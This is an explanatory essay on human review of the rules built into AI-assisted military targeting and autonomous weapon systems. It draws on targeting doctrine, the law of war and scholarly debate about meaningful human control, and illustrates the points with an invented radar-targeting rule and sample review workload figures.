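# Human review of the rules built into AI targeting systems

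## What rules does a targeting system contain, and who sets them?

A military targeting system is a computer system that helps armed forces find, identify or attack people and objects. Some are weapons that select their own targets after launch. Others are headquarters programs that show an analyst possible targets, such as buildings or vehicles. Both apply rules that people wrote, set or trained into them in advance. These rules specify what a target looks like, how strong a match has to be, where and when the system may act, and which places are off limits. The term "targeting rule" covers any instruction, parameter, threshold or learned pattern that determines what a system treats as a target or recommends for attack.

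A single rule can apply to many targets, so a mistake in it repeats until someone notices. That is the basic reason for people to review the rules themselves, and to review them again when the enemy, the data or the software changes. "Meaningful human review" has no settled legal definition, but a workable one is review by people with the knowledge, time, independence and authority to change or withdraw a rule. "Meaningful human control", the more common phrase in diplomacy, is the broader demand that people, not machines, determine the use of force.

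### The joint targeting cycle

Armed forces choose most planned targets through a staff procedure known as the joint targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), a US manual on the subject, divides it into six phases, some of which can overlap:

1. The commander sets objectives and issues guidance, including priorities and the criteria for identifying a target.
2. Analysts develop targets. They study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, work down to single sites, vehicles and people, and open an electronic folder on each candidate. A validation board then checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire).
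3. Staff match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property nearby.
4. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the missions and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the commander's guidance.

Candidates that pass validation go onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if they are subject to conditions, such as "Do not use cluster munitions," one of the manual's examples. The same phases appear in the U.S. Air Force instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (8 June 2026).

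NATO has a close equivalent. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a legal study from the University of Exeter, describes it as a series of filters. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, decides which sets of targets may be considered. Intelligence staff hold back candidates they know too little about, legal advisers assess whether an attack would be lawful, and commanders rank what is left. Just before firing, the crew must make a "positive identification", confirming that the object in front of them is the one headquarters validated. So nobody selects the target at a single moment, and an army could in principle hand each filter to a machine.

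Staff use the full cycle for deliberate targeting, when they know of a target early enough to plan. Dynamic targeting is for targets identified too late for that. The same checks apply, but one small team often makes them in quick succession, and staff may know less about the target before the strike, according to the Joint Chiefs' manual. Deliberate targeting can be very slow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalls planners telling him that approval for a strike on the Islamic State group in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. Such delays are a large part of the argument for buying targeting software.

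### Where software enters

AI is now used at every stage of targeting, though through separate tools. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, applies image recognition to drone video and satellite pictures to help analysts find possible targets. Israel's Habsora system ("the Gospel") reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data before it raises an alert, for example by testing whether a flagged phone number is at a particular address. Armies reportedly use other tools to rank targets. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that the United States also uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and even automate the targeting workflow, and that Israeli databases track and update thousands of targets "banked" before a conflict. Palantir has also demonstrated software that looks for civilians in or next to a building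 proposed as a target.

Sari finds no existing system that automates the whole process. Judging how far to believe an intelligence source is among the hardest parts to automate. Where the process is partly automated, the staff's role varies widely, from making a real choice to doing little except confirming the software's output.

All the programs just described are decision-support systems. They analyse data and recommend targets or actions, and a person makes at least one decision before a strike. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The standard example is the Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries. It flies to a preset area, circles while it listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives at a radar that matches. No one needs to know the radar's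 location beforehand or confirm the choice of target. If the radar stops emitting before the Harpy hits it, the Harpy aborts the attack.

The distinction has little to do with how sophisticated a weapon is. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari would exclude them because a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it and does not compare possible targets. Both accounts exclude a missile fired at one radar that an operator has already chosen, however sophisticated its seeker.

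Reviewers need to know what safeguards remain if a rule is wrong. In a decision-support system, a bad rule produces a bad suggestion, which a person may still reject, while in an autonomous weapon it produces a strike unless an operator is watching and stops it. The ICRC reports that such supervision is currently the norm for nearly all autonomous weapons, and that the trend is towards looser limits on where forces use them and the targets they use them against.

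### The parts of a rule

An invented rule shows the parts:

*Engage an object classified as a military radar with confidence of at least 0.9, inside a set area and period, if no protected site is recorded within 200 metres.*

In a decision-support system the rule would begin with "recommend", but it would otherwise be the same. It permits an engagement when the confidence score *s* ≥ 0.9, the object lies in the area *A*, the time falls in the period *T*, and the distance *d* to the nearest protected site on record is more than 200 metres. All four conditions must hold, so tightening one can only remove permitted engagements and loosening one can only add them. But a strict setting for one condition does not correct a fault in another. If the classifier gives a civilian weather radar a score of 0.93, and the radar stands alone in a field inside the area, the 200-metre limit does not protect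 it.

A target profile, such as "military radar," is the set of characteristics that a targeting system matches against sensor data or records. The Harpy's profile is its library of radio signatures. Other profiles use an object's shape, heat, or speed and direction of travel.

**Threshold.** The 0.9 is the score above which the system treats a match as good enough to act on or report. The law does not set this number. The national standards of certainty that Sari collects are all in words: Norway asks that a target be more likely than not a lawful one, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". A score of 0.9 does not by itself mean a 90 per cent chance that the match is right. That chance depends on how the model behaves in tests and how closely the tests resemble the war. Sari thinks the search for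 one fixed legal level is misconceived, because the certainty an attacker needs should vary with the military advantage at stake and the danger of a mistake. If that is correct, any fixed threshold in the software simplifies the law, and somebody has to choose it and defend it.

**Limits of area and time** matter because the user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set off a strike, or exactly when. The ICRC therefore wants the user to be satisfied, before activation, that every possible strike across the whole area and period would be lawful. Whether anyone can make that judgement in advance is disputed. Conditions are more likely to change over a larger area or a longer period. By one account that Sari cites, the Harpy can search for about two and a half hours, long enough for conditions on a road to change considerably.

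**Exclusions.** The last clause depends on a no-strike list, a register of protected sites that forces must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites and the embassies of countries outside the war as examples, and expect the list to be updated continuously. The 200-metre clause does not protect a clinic that nobody has recorded. Germany attached a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), an earlier edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine, to make clear that some entries are there for reasons of policy, so an attack on a listed site is not always a breach of law. More importantly for civilians, a place's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target.

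**Limits on the age of data.** The invented rule sets no age limit, so "recorded" could mean this morning or eight years ago. A better version might, to use invented figures again, discard any position report older than thirty minutes, or refuse to rely on a record of a building's use that no analyst has confirmed in the past ninety days. In the practice that Sari surveys, British guidance requires constant review of target lists in light of new information, and the Danish and Norwegian manuals are explicit that putting something on an approved list does not end the duty to verify it. Validation can come weeks before the strike. Yet the standards use terms like "sufficiently current" and give no number of hours or days. Without a number, software will treat old and new records alike.

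### Written and learned rules

A written rule is one that people have stated explicitly and can read. In the radar example, the 0.9, the map boundary, the dates and the 200 metres are all written, so a reviewer can dispute them in an ordinary conversation.

Whether anyone can read the rule behind "classified as a military radar" depends on the classifier. If it uses a library of signatures, someone can go through the entries. An image model trained on photographs has no such entries and relies instead on a learned rule. Engineers gave the model labelled examples and adjusted it until its answers matched the labels, and what it now treats as a radar exists only as its behaviour.

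Rafael, an Israeli company, says its SPICE-250 guided bomb uses deep learning to learn the characteristics of a type of target before the strike, then matches them against images from its camera on approach. Sari contrasts this with the Harpy, which confirms its target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar emission. A learned profile relies on proxies, such as features that mobile missile launchers usually have, and is only as reliable as the link between those features and the target. Sari also sees a problem if such a system adjusts its own profile or threshold, because it is then hard to tell whether it is applying a rule that people approved or making a new one. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing".

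Most real systems will combine written and learned rules by applying a written threshold, such as 0.9, to the scores a learned profile produces. This combination is easy to misread because retraining the model changes which objects score above 0.9, while the threshold and the signed document that contains it stay the same.

### Who sets the rules and who can change them

Legal writing tends to credit "the operator" with all of this. In practice the word covers people who may never meet.

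The developer builds the sensor and the classifier and decides which settings a user can adjust. If the target profile is learned, the people who choose and label the training data shape it most, and they may be outside the chain of command. Lawyers mostly advise. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, military lawyers work alongside planners, operators and intelligence staff, advising on the law of war and interpreting the rules of engagement. Lawyers also carry out the legal reviews that many states must conduct before adopting a new weapon. The commander issues the identification criteria, sets the area and period for an operation, and is responsible for approving targets. The operator then sets up the particular mission. With the SPICE-250, for example, the pilot picks the target type in flight and assigns a target to each weapon.

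Who can change a rule in the field depends on which part is being changed. A commander can redraw an area for the next day's mission. Under the US manual, however, a unit that wants to exceed a condition on a restricted target needs approval from the headquarters that imposed it. Similarly, the US Air Force requires unit staff who alter a weapons solution from higher command to send the change to the authority responsible for the engagement, who validates it before the mission.

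People at a forward base cannot edit a learned profile directly, as they could a number. They can raise the threshold, shrink the area, switch the system off, or send examples of its mistakes to the developer and wait for a fix.

Some changes to targeting rules are hard to recognize as rule changes. Sari reports that, according to Rafael, the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a SPICE-250 bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another, and that automatic selection of a second target is a possible upgrade. A line in a policy document could therefore help shift the choice of target from the pilot to the bomb, and a reviewer who looked only at the software might miss it.

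### The law that the rules have to satisfy

International humanitarian law, or the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its principles apply to almost every targeting rule.

Distinction means that forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves are also protected. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A military radar is usually a straightforward case because it is military by nature. A civilian lorry carrying soldiers to the front meets the test only during that use. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by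 nature, because a target profile that fits the lorry when it carries soldiers will also fit it when it carries refugees.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula settles what is excessive. The 200-metre clause in the radar rule is a crude substitute for this judgment because it does not weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It would allow a strike on a minor radar beside a full apartment block that is not on the list, and forbid a strike on a vital radar 190 metres from a school that has been empty for years.

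The rules on precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the harm too great. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Sari breaks verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one those findings describe. With a Harpy, people settle the legal status in advance by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and the machine does much of the other three tasks.

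### Three levels of review

In rule-level review, a person examines a targeting rule that will apply to many targets. A reviewer of the radar rule would ask whether 0.9 is high enough, whether 200 metres suits the warhead, and how old the no-strike data can be. The answers become part of the rule and apply to every later engagement.

Case-level review is human examination of one proposed target before attack. Reviewers check, for example, whether an object on a hill is really an enemy radar and who lives below it. This level includes the validation board and the crew's positive identification. Even in ordinary targeting, such review is limited. The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat "vetting", in which intelligence agencies double-check what a target is, as optional. They reserve it for targets that are at high risk of being misidentified or that may have both civilian and military uses, because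 vetting everything would overwhelm the agencies. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander. With an autonomous weapon, nobody can review the individual target before launch, because nobody yet knows which object it will be.

After-action review examines what a strike did and whether the rule should have permitted it. Some of the evidence comes from the targeting cycle's assessment phase, in which U.S. Air Force targeting staff study weapon video, mission reports and the damage to the target. But they do this mainly to establish whether the weapon worked and whether the target is out of action. If the Harpy-like weapon in the invented example destroys the weather radar in the field, a damage report can accurately record a direct hit. To find and correct the error, someone must ask why the classifier gave the radar a score of 0.93 and be able to get the rule changed before the next launch.

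## Can reviewing the rules do the work of judging each target?

If the staff get the classifier corrected, they prevent the same mistake at every later launch, including those nobody will examine, whereas a reviewer who catches it on one proposed target saves only that weather radar. This is the main argument for rule-level review, and it has persuaded some lawyers, philosophers and governments that people can control a targeting system mainly by controlling its rules. Critics reply that somebody still has to judge each particular target, and that nobody can do that in advance by working on the rules.

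### Control in advance

The legal argument starts from command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders liable for some crimes of their subordinates. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a US military commission convicted for failing to prevent atrocities by his troops. Buchan and Tsagourias's *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) lists the doctrine's elements: a superior and a subordinate, a commander who knew or should have known of the crime, a failure to prevent or repress it, and causality.

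Peter Margulies, an American law professor, applied the doctrine of command responsibility to machines in *Making Autonomous Weapons Accountable* (2017). Under his standard of "dynamic diligence", a commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to keep assessing its inputs, its outputs and how well the people who work with it understand it. The commander must also keep adjusting its parameters, such as how long it may operate, how far it may travel and how much civilian harm it may risk. One approval at the start is not enough, because the enemy adapts and the software changes. A commander who skipped the assessments or ignored their findings would be in much the same position as an officer who ignored reports of abuses by the troops. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller proposes the doctrine as a model for defining meaningful human control.

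Human Rights Watch (2015) expects commanders of fully autonomous weapons to escape liability under the doctrine in most cases, because it depends on what they knew or ought to have known. Repeated review partly answers this concern, since a commander who has signed a rule, read a report that the rule misclassifies weather radars as military ones and left it in force cannot easily plead ignorance. But no such report exists before the first bad strike, and a commander who wanted to stay ignorant would have a reason to commission fewer reports. Margulies's standard addresses that incentive by making the assessment itself a duty, but it does much less about the first strike.

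The Dutch government has defended a broader idea, the "wider loop". The narrow loop is the minutes or seconds in which a weapon finds and strikes a target. The wider loop includes everything the staff did earlier, when they set the objectives, chose the category of target, picked the weapon and drew the area on the map. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, the Dutch view is that commanders exercise meaningful human control at this planning stage. A comparison with artillery partly supports this view, since a crew firing over a hill cannot see what the shell will hit, yet few people would say that nobody controls artillery. But somebody chose the spot the crew is firing at for what was on it, whereas the user of a Harpy may have no idea where the radars are.

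Cherry (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, arguing that the existing law of war, together with responsible state policy and practice on how forces buy, develop, review and use weapons, provides enough command and control. This argument depends heavily on states acting responsibly, because written procedures control a weapon only if people carry them out properly.

There is also a psychological argument for deciding early. People who watch screens for hours get bored, lose focus and miss things. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, points out that the usual remedies change the display or redistribute tasks but leave the tempo of the operation alone. Devitt proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients set out their medical care before they lose the ability to decide. Commanders would work out slowly and in writing what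 a system may do, then hold themselves to account for it. The proposal shares a weakness with the medical documents, since families and doctors regularly face situations that the patient did not foresee.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers a theory of control that fits this. It sets two conditions, derived from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The first, "tracking", requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

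Neither condition requires a person to trigger the weapon, so a planner who went home hours ago might satisfy both. An operator who is ready to fire can still fail both. In the radar example, the force attacks military radars because they guide missiles. A weather radar guides no missiles, so a weapon that attacks one has stopped tracking the force's reasons. Tracing fails if the officer who approved the 0.9 threshold did not know how the classifier behaves around civilian equipment.

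Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, likewise start from the premise that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, does not exercise substantive control. This matters for the comparison because, without rule-level review, the person approving each target is often hurried and seldom has time to study it carefully.

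Still, tracking is a demanding standard, because the relevant moral reasons include ones that nobody thought to put in a rule, such as an ambulance having just parked beside the radar. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe what a controlled system would do, but that doesn't settle whether a reviewed set of rules can produce one.

### The review loop and its arithmetic

Dynamic diligence, the wider loop and the tracking condition all need some procedure for keeping a rule in line with what people want from it. For the invented radar rule, with its 0.9 threshold and 200-metre limit, the procedure might work as follows.

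1. **State the rule.** Staff write down the target profile, the threshold, the limits and the names of those who can change them. They cannot write out a learned profile, so they record the exact version of the model and how it behaved in tests.
2. **Predict its effects.** They run the rule on recordings from the area before anyone activates the weapon, and commit themselves to a forecast: say, forty engagements in a week, at most one of them on something other than a military radar. Without a forecast on file, almost any result will look acceptable afterwards.
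3. **Observe outcomes.** They find out what the weapon actually hit. The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the classifier, which will have scored all its own matches at 0.9 or better.
4. **Compare the outcomes with law and values.** Was each object a military objective? Was the expected civilian harm excessive? And would the commander have wanted the strike, even if it was lawful? A force might regret destroying a lawful radar at the only airfield still receiving food aid.
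5. **Revise or withdraw the rule.** Then they go back to the forecast, because the new version will have errors of its own.

Observation is probably the weakest point in wartime, because the weapon may have destroyed the evidence, the site may be behind enemy lines, and the staff who could investigate are planning the next strikes.

A hypothetical example shows why reviewing the rules appeals to anyone running a system at high volume. Suppose that decision-support software recommends 1,000 targets a day and a faulty rule misclassifies 2 per cent of them, or 20 targets. Reviewers who examine every target and catch half of the errors leave 10. Correcting the rule removes all 20, and the next day's 20 as well. At twenty minutes a target, examining every case would also take about 333 reviewer-hours a day, which requires 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

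So far rule-level review wins easily, but only because the example assumes that somebody already knows about the fault. Let *D* be the number of days until the staff find and correct it, and *c* the share of wrong targets that case-level reviewers catch in the meantime. The number of wrong targets that get through is then

20 × *D* × (1 − *c*).

If it takes ten days to discover an error in the rules and nobody checks individual targets, 200 wrong targets get through. Reviewers who catch half of them would reduce that to 100. Checking individual targets is most valuable before the review of the rules has found the error.

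Checking individual targets also helps to end that period. Suppose the staff cannot spare 333 hours but can check a random 150 of the day's targets, which takes 50 hours. If 2 per cent of targets are wrong, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong target is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. If reviewers miss half of the wrong targets they check, they have about a 78 per cent chance of catching at least one. A single error does not show which rule is at fault, but a force that stops checking individual targets altogether loses much of the information it needs to review its rules.

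Two other assumptions favour rule-level review. The first is that all 20 errors come from one rule. If five instead come from mistyped map coordinates, correcting the rule removes 15 and leaves five that only a check of the individual target is likely to find. The second is that the correction removes no right targets. Raising a threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 might remove most of the wrong targets along with a hundred right ones, and a commander under pressure may well refuse the change.

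In the example, 980 targets count as correct only because they belong to the category the rule describes, and nobody has yet checked who is near them.

### What nobody can verify before launch

Sari makes the most careful legal objection to relying on advance review, but ultimately supports automation much more than that objection might suggest.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Sari argues that these words refer to particular people and objects, not to classes of them. A staff officer can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without learning whether a particular shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. International courts have read the law similarly. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik,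 the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges held that the character of a zone does not determine the status of the people in it.

Sari identifies four elements of verification, and people can complete only one of them in advance, the legal characterisation of the category. Rule-level reviewers can also test how well a system gathers information and how far to trust it. They cannot carry out the fourth element, which Sari calls individuation, because it means confirming that the particular object about to be hit belongs to the category, and the system has not yet selected an object when the user activates the weapon. In ordinary targeting, the crew confirms the target by positive identification just before firing. With a Harpy,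 confirmation depends on a match against the signature library, perhaps an hour or two after the last human decision. Sari concludes that nobody can fully discharge the duty to verify at activation, and that the duty continues until the system has selected a target.

A reviewer can approve the method a system will use to verify its targets, and can test it thoroughly, but doing so does not verify any target, however good the rules are.

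The same applies to proportionality, with worse practical consequences. Nobody can weigh the civilian harm from destroying an unknown object in an unknown place against the advantage of destroying it. Sari sees three options. The weapon can send back its sensor data and let a person decide, which takes time and needs a working radio link. It can make the judgement itself, which hardly any expert thinks current AI can do. Or the developer can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property.

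Reviewers could write, test and tighten the last of these like any other rule. It is much better than the 200-metre clause, which depends on a list of sites that somebody compiled earlier. But it makes the weapon far less useful, because an enemy who learned of the rule could protect a radar by parking a civilian van next to it. Sari also doubts that a weapon could avoid every civilian object even where it could avoid civilians, and few places on land seem to be free of objects such as sheds and fences.

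### Who has to make the legal assessment

The ICRC agrees that users of an autonomous weapon do not know what it will strike, but draws the opposite conclusion about who must judge. It holds that machines may carry out technical tasks, but only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Since an autonomous weapon needs no human action after activation, people must finish their legal assessments before activating it. The ICRC therefore treats each attack as starting at activation. It cites as precedent the amended protocol on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

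Its examples show how much such an assessment can depend on context. Forces may not attack a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them. If he steals them to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses his protection while he does so, but the two thefts may look identical. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look, to a sensor, much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC does not believe that anyone could write a target profile to cover all this, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It is hard to see how a reviewer could fix a rule for recognising surrender when states do not agree on what surrender looks like.

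For weapons aimed at objects, the ICRC relies heavily on advance review but does not consider it sufficient. In 2019 it rejected the wider loop by name. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote its statement that such concepts "do not adequately capture the requirement for human control" under the law of war. It also holds that instructions issued before an attack are never sufficient precautions by themselves, because attackers must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and it wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. But it requires people to make the legal assessment before activation, which is the kind of work that rule-level reviewers do. A commander who follows the ICRC's advice would approve a rule for a short period, a small area, a few strikes and a type of target whose status does not change quickly, such as a warship, with no civilians present. The ICRC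 and the Dutch therefore disagree largely about how much a commander may leave open, since both expect people to exercise judgement beforehand.

Sari replies with a dilemma. If only people may complete the verification, and they cannot complete it until the target exists, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, including those that navies have used against incoming missiles for decades. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept something close to that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. The alternative to accepting it is to give up the claim that a machine may never carry out part of a legal assessment.

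Sari would not require a person to judge each target. On Sari's reading, Article 57 tells planners and decision-makers what they must achieve, but does not require a person to exercise judgement at the moment of attack or forbid planners to use a machine as their instrument. Marco Sassòli, one of several scholars whom Sari cites in support, accepts that planners may be far away in both time and place if they define the parameters of the attack and make sure that the robot has the information it needs to apply them. These conditions come close to describing the purpose of rule-level review.

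Sari thinks even the rule on doubt, which requires attackers to presume that a person or a normally civilian object is civilian if in doubt, could operate as a threshold. A weapon that holds fire below a set confidence level treats the object as protected, which is all the rule requires. Whether a reasonable commander would consider the threshold high enough is a question about the programming.

This last step seems too quick. A confidence score reflects how closely an object resembles what the system has in its library or learned in training, but legal doubt can arise from other facts. Suppose that an enemy radar crew has surrendered, and civilian air-traffic controllers are now using the radar to guide relief flights. The signal is the same as yesterday's, so the classifier may well return a score of 0.97. An officer who had heard about the surrender would have serious doubts, but the score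 would not reflect them. Raising the confidence threshold cannot solve this problem, because the score does not measure the fact that creates the doubt. Reviewers can add other safeguards, such as a check for recent reports about the site, if they think of such cases.

Sari's permission to delegate also has limits. Article 57 requires "everything feasible", so people should verify a target, other things being equal, if they can do it more reliably than the machine and have time. The ICRC adds that an attacker cannot use the speed of a weapon as an excuse. If another available weapon would have left time for someone to step in and spare civilians, the attacker may have to use that one. Sari gives more weight to military disadvantage, and would allow a force to delegate all four elements to the machine if a human check would destroy the military advantage and the machine is good enough. Those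 conditions are easier to meet for a ship under missile attack than for a radar that has stood in the same place for days.

The ICRC's paper leaves out decision-support systems, but the argument from feasibility should apply to them more strongly. A person already has to approve the strike, so it is hard to claim that nobody could have checked the target. If nobody checked it, a commander could not explain why by saying that the staff had carefully reviewed the rule.

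States have yet to choose between the two readings. A June 2026 draft from the UN-backed group of government experts negotiating on autonomous weapons includes the phrase "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". As Sari points out, this could mean that a person must make each assessment, or only that a person must be accountable for it.

### Targets of opportunity

Amoroso and Tamburrini's criticism of the wider loop is more practical. They want human control to stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, to keep somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives and property. They accept that control at the planning stage may help when staff already know a target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. But they find it "largely unhelpful" for dynamic targeting, where the target turns up during the operation.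 This problem is worse with a weapon that loiters for a long time, because the conditions under which the commander approved it may no longer hold when it finds a target. The state owes a duty of care to the civilians below, and its agents can do nothing to fulfil it after launch.

Better rules can help a good deal here. The reviewer of a Harpy-like weapon could cut the search from two and a half hours to ten minutes, shrink the area to one valley, require fresh surveillance of the valley before each launch and insist on a working recall signal. Each change brings the human judgement closer to the strike. With tight enough limits, the weapon searches so small a place for so short a time that the commander has in effect chosen the target. But forces buy loitering weapons to find things whose location they do not know, so a weapon this limited loses most of its purpose, and there will be strong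 pressure to loosen the limits again.

Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer to vary the human role with the situation. They adapt a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it |
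| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no one involved after activation |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default. States could agree on exceptions, using "if-then" rules based on the mission, the place and the way the system works. Level 3 might be enough for a planned attack on a mapped target, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 4 might be enough for defences against incoming shells and missiles, such as the American Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would all be reasons for more human control. The proposal rules out Level 5, which is roughly where the wider loop would allow a weapon to operate.

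These exceptions are themselves rules that people write in advance and apply to many targets, so Amoroso and Tamburrini do not oppose control by rules. Their rules determine how closely someone must examine each target, but someone must still examine it. This could save a lot of work. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 daily targets in the earlier example are mapped sites that need a five-minute confirmation, and the other 300 need the full twenty minutes. The total falls from 333 hours to about 158. However, the sorting has to be accurate. If the software files a lorry in a market town under "mapped sites", a target that badly needs scrutiny loses most of it, so people must review the sorting rule too.

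Their scheme also leaves a gap at level 2, where most decision-support systems are claimed to operate. A person who picks from a list of suggestions nominally has more control than one who approves a single proposal, but the software determines what is on the list, and the person may know little about what it left off. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to address this by proposing that operators be trained to learn where the system fails, and that the system be designed to give them information and reasons they can understand. They concede that current deep-learning systems mostly cannot provide such information and reasons.

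### The freedom to refrain

All the objections so far suppose that the machine might get something wrong. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon obeys the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. They still think there is a strong reason not to use it without a person who can intervene.

The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them, so a soldier with an enemy in the sights may always decide not to fire. Shany and Shereshevsky borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who took it from George Orwell's account of fighting in Spain. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because the trousers made him look like a fellow creature and not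 like a "Fascist". A weapon that strikes whatever its rule permits will never hold back in this way, and making it follow the rule more reliably removes the choice more completely.

Shany and Shereshevsky want the outcome to remain open, so that the soldier keeps some agency and the person targeted keeps some hope, even if what saves him is a whim. Others have argued instead from human compassion. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges that argument along with other critiques that depend on machines not being human. He points out that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who feel none and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky largely avoid this objection because they do not claim that human choice makes war less bloody.

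That makes the argument hard to refute with casualty figures, but it also makes it harder to judge how much weight the argument deserves. A soldier might spare one man on a whim and shoot the next on another. Much ordinary warfare also offers no such moment already, since a bomber crew at 8,000 metres cannot see a man holding up his trousers, as Orwell did. If it is enough that someone in the chain of command could have decided otherwise, then the officer who decides whether to launch a Harpy also meets that standard. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably answer that a bomber crew can still turn back, whereas the last chance to reconsider an autonomous weapon's attack is at activation. This difference is real, but smaller than the Orwell story suggests. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument.

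They also concede that a developer might program restraint into a weapon, and this concession matters more for rule-level review. They see few signs of any state planning to do so, but nothing stops reviewers from writing rules that are stricter than the law. A force could forbid attacks on retreating columns, cap the number of strikes in a day, or spare lawful targets whose destruction would gain it little. At the fourth step of the loop, a reviewer who asks whether the commander would have wanted a lawful strike is exercising the freedom to refrain on behalf of everyone the rule covers. Such rules might spare far more people than the occasional soldier who chooses not to fire. They would also answer one of Shany and Shereshevsky's main worries, that automation will lead armies that once used force selectively to attack every legitimate target all the time.

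No rule can provide mercy for a reason that nobody anticipated. The staff officers on Orwell's front could have worked on their targeting rules for a year without thinking to spare a soldier because he was holding up his trousers. Shany and Shereshevsky add that a machine programmed to show restraint would still be following a script. A better rule therefore cannot satisfy anyone who thinks that people facing death are owed the possibility of an unscripted decision, though this may not matter to someone who cares mainly about how many of them survive.

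Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend their argument to decision-support systems, because a person still makes the final choice. They treat the formal ability to refuse as enough, even if the person nearly always defers to the software. Roff and Moyes's standard is stricter and seems better on this point. An officer who sees only a map reference and a score of 0.93 is free to refuse, but has seen nothing that could prompt a refusal, such as the person being targeted.

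## What do law and military policy require, and when must a review be repeated?

The law of war requires states to review new weapons, but it does not specifically require them to review targeting rules. Governments have added more detailed requirements. Most of these requirements apply when a state develops or buys a system. The rules inside the system keep changing after that, so it matters a great deal which changes require another review.

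### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty that also contains the duty to verify targets, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A lawyer reviewing a Harpy-like weapon would ask whether any treaty bans it, whether users can direct it at a particular military objective and whether they can limit its effects. The lawyer might approve it for open country but not for cities.

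The article binds the treaty's more than 170 parties, which do not include the United States or Israel. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. Each state decides who conducts its reviews. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre conduct them, and in the United States, mainly the lawyers of each armed service do.

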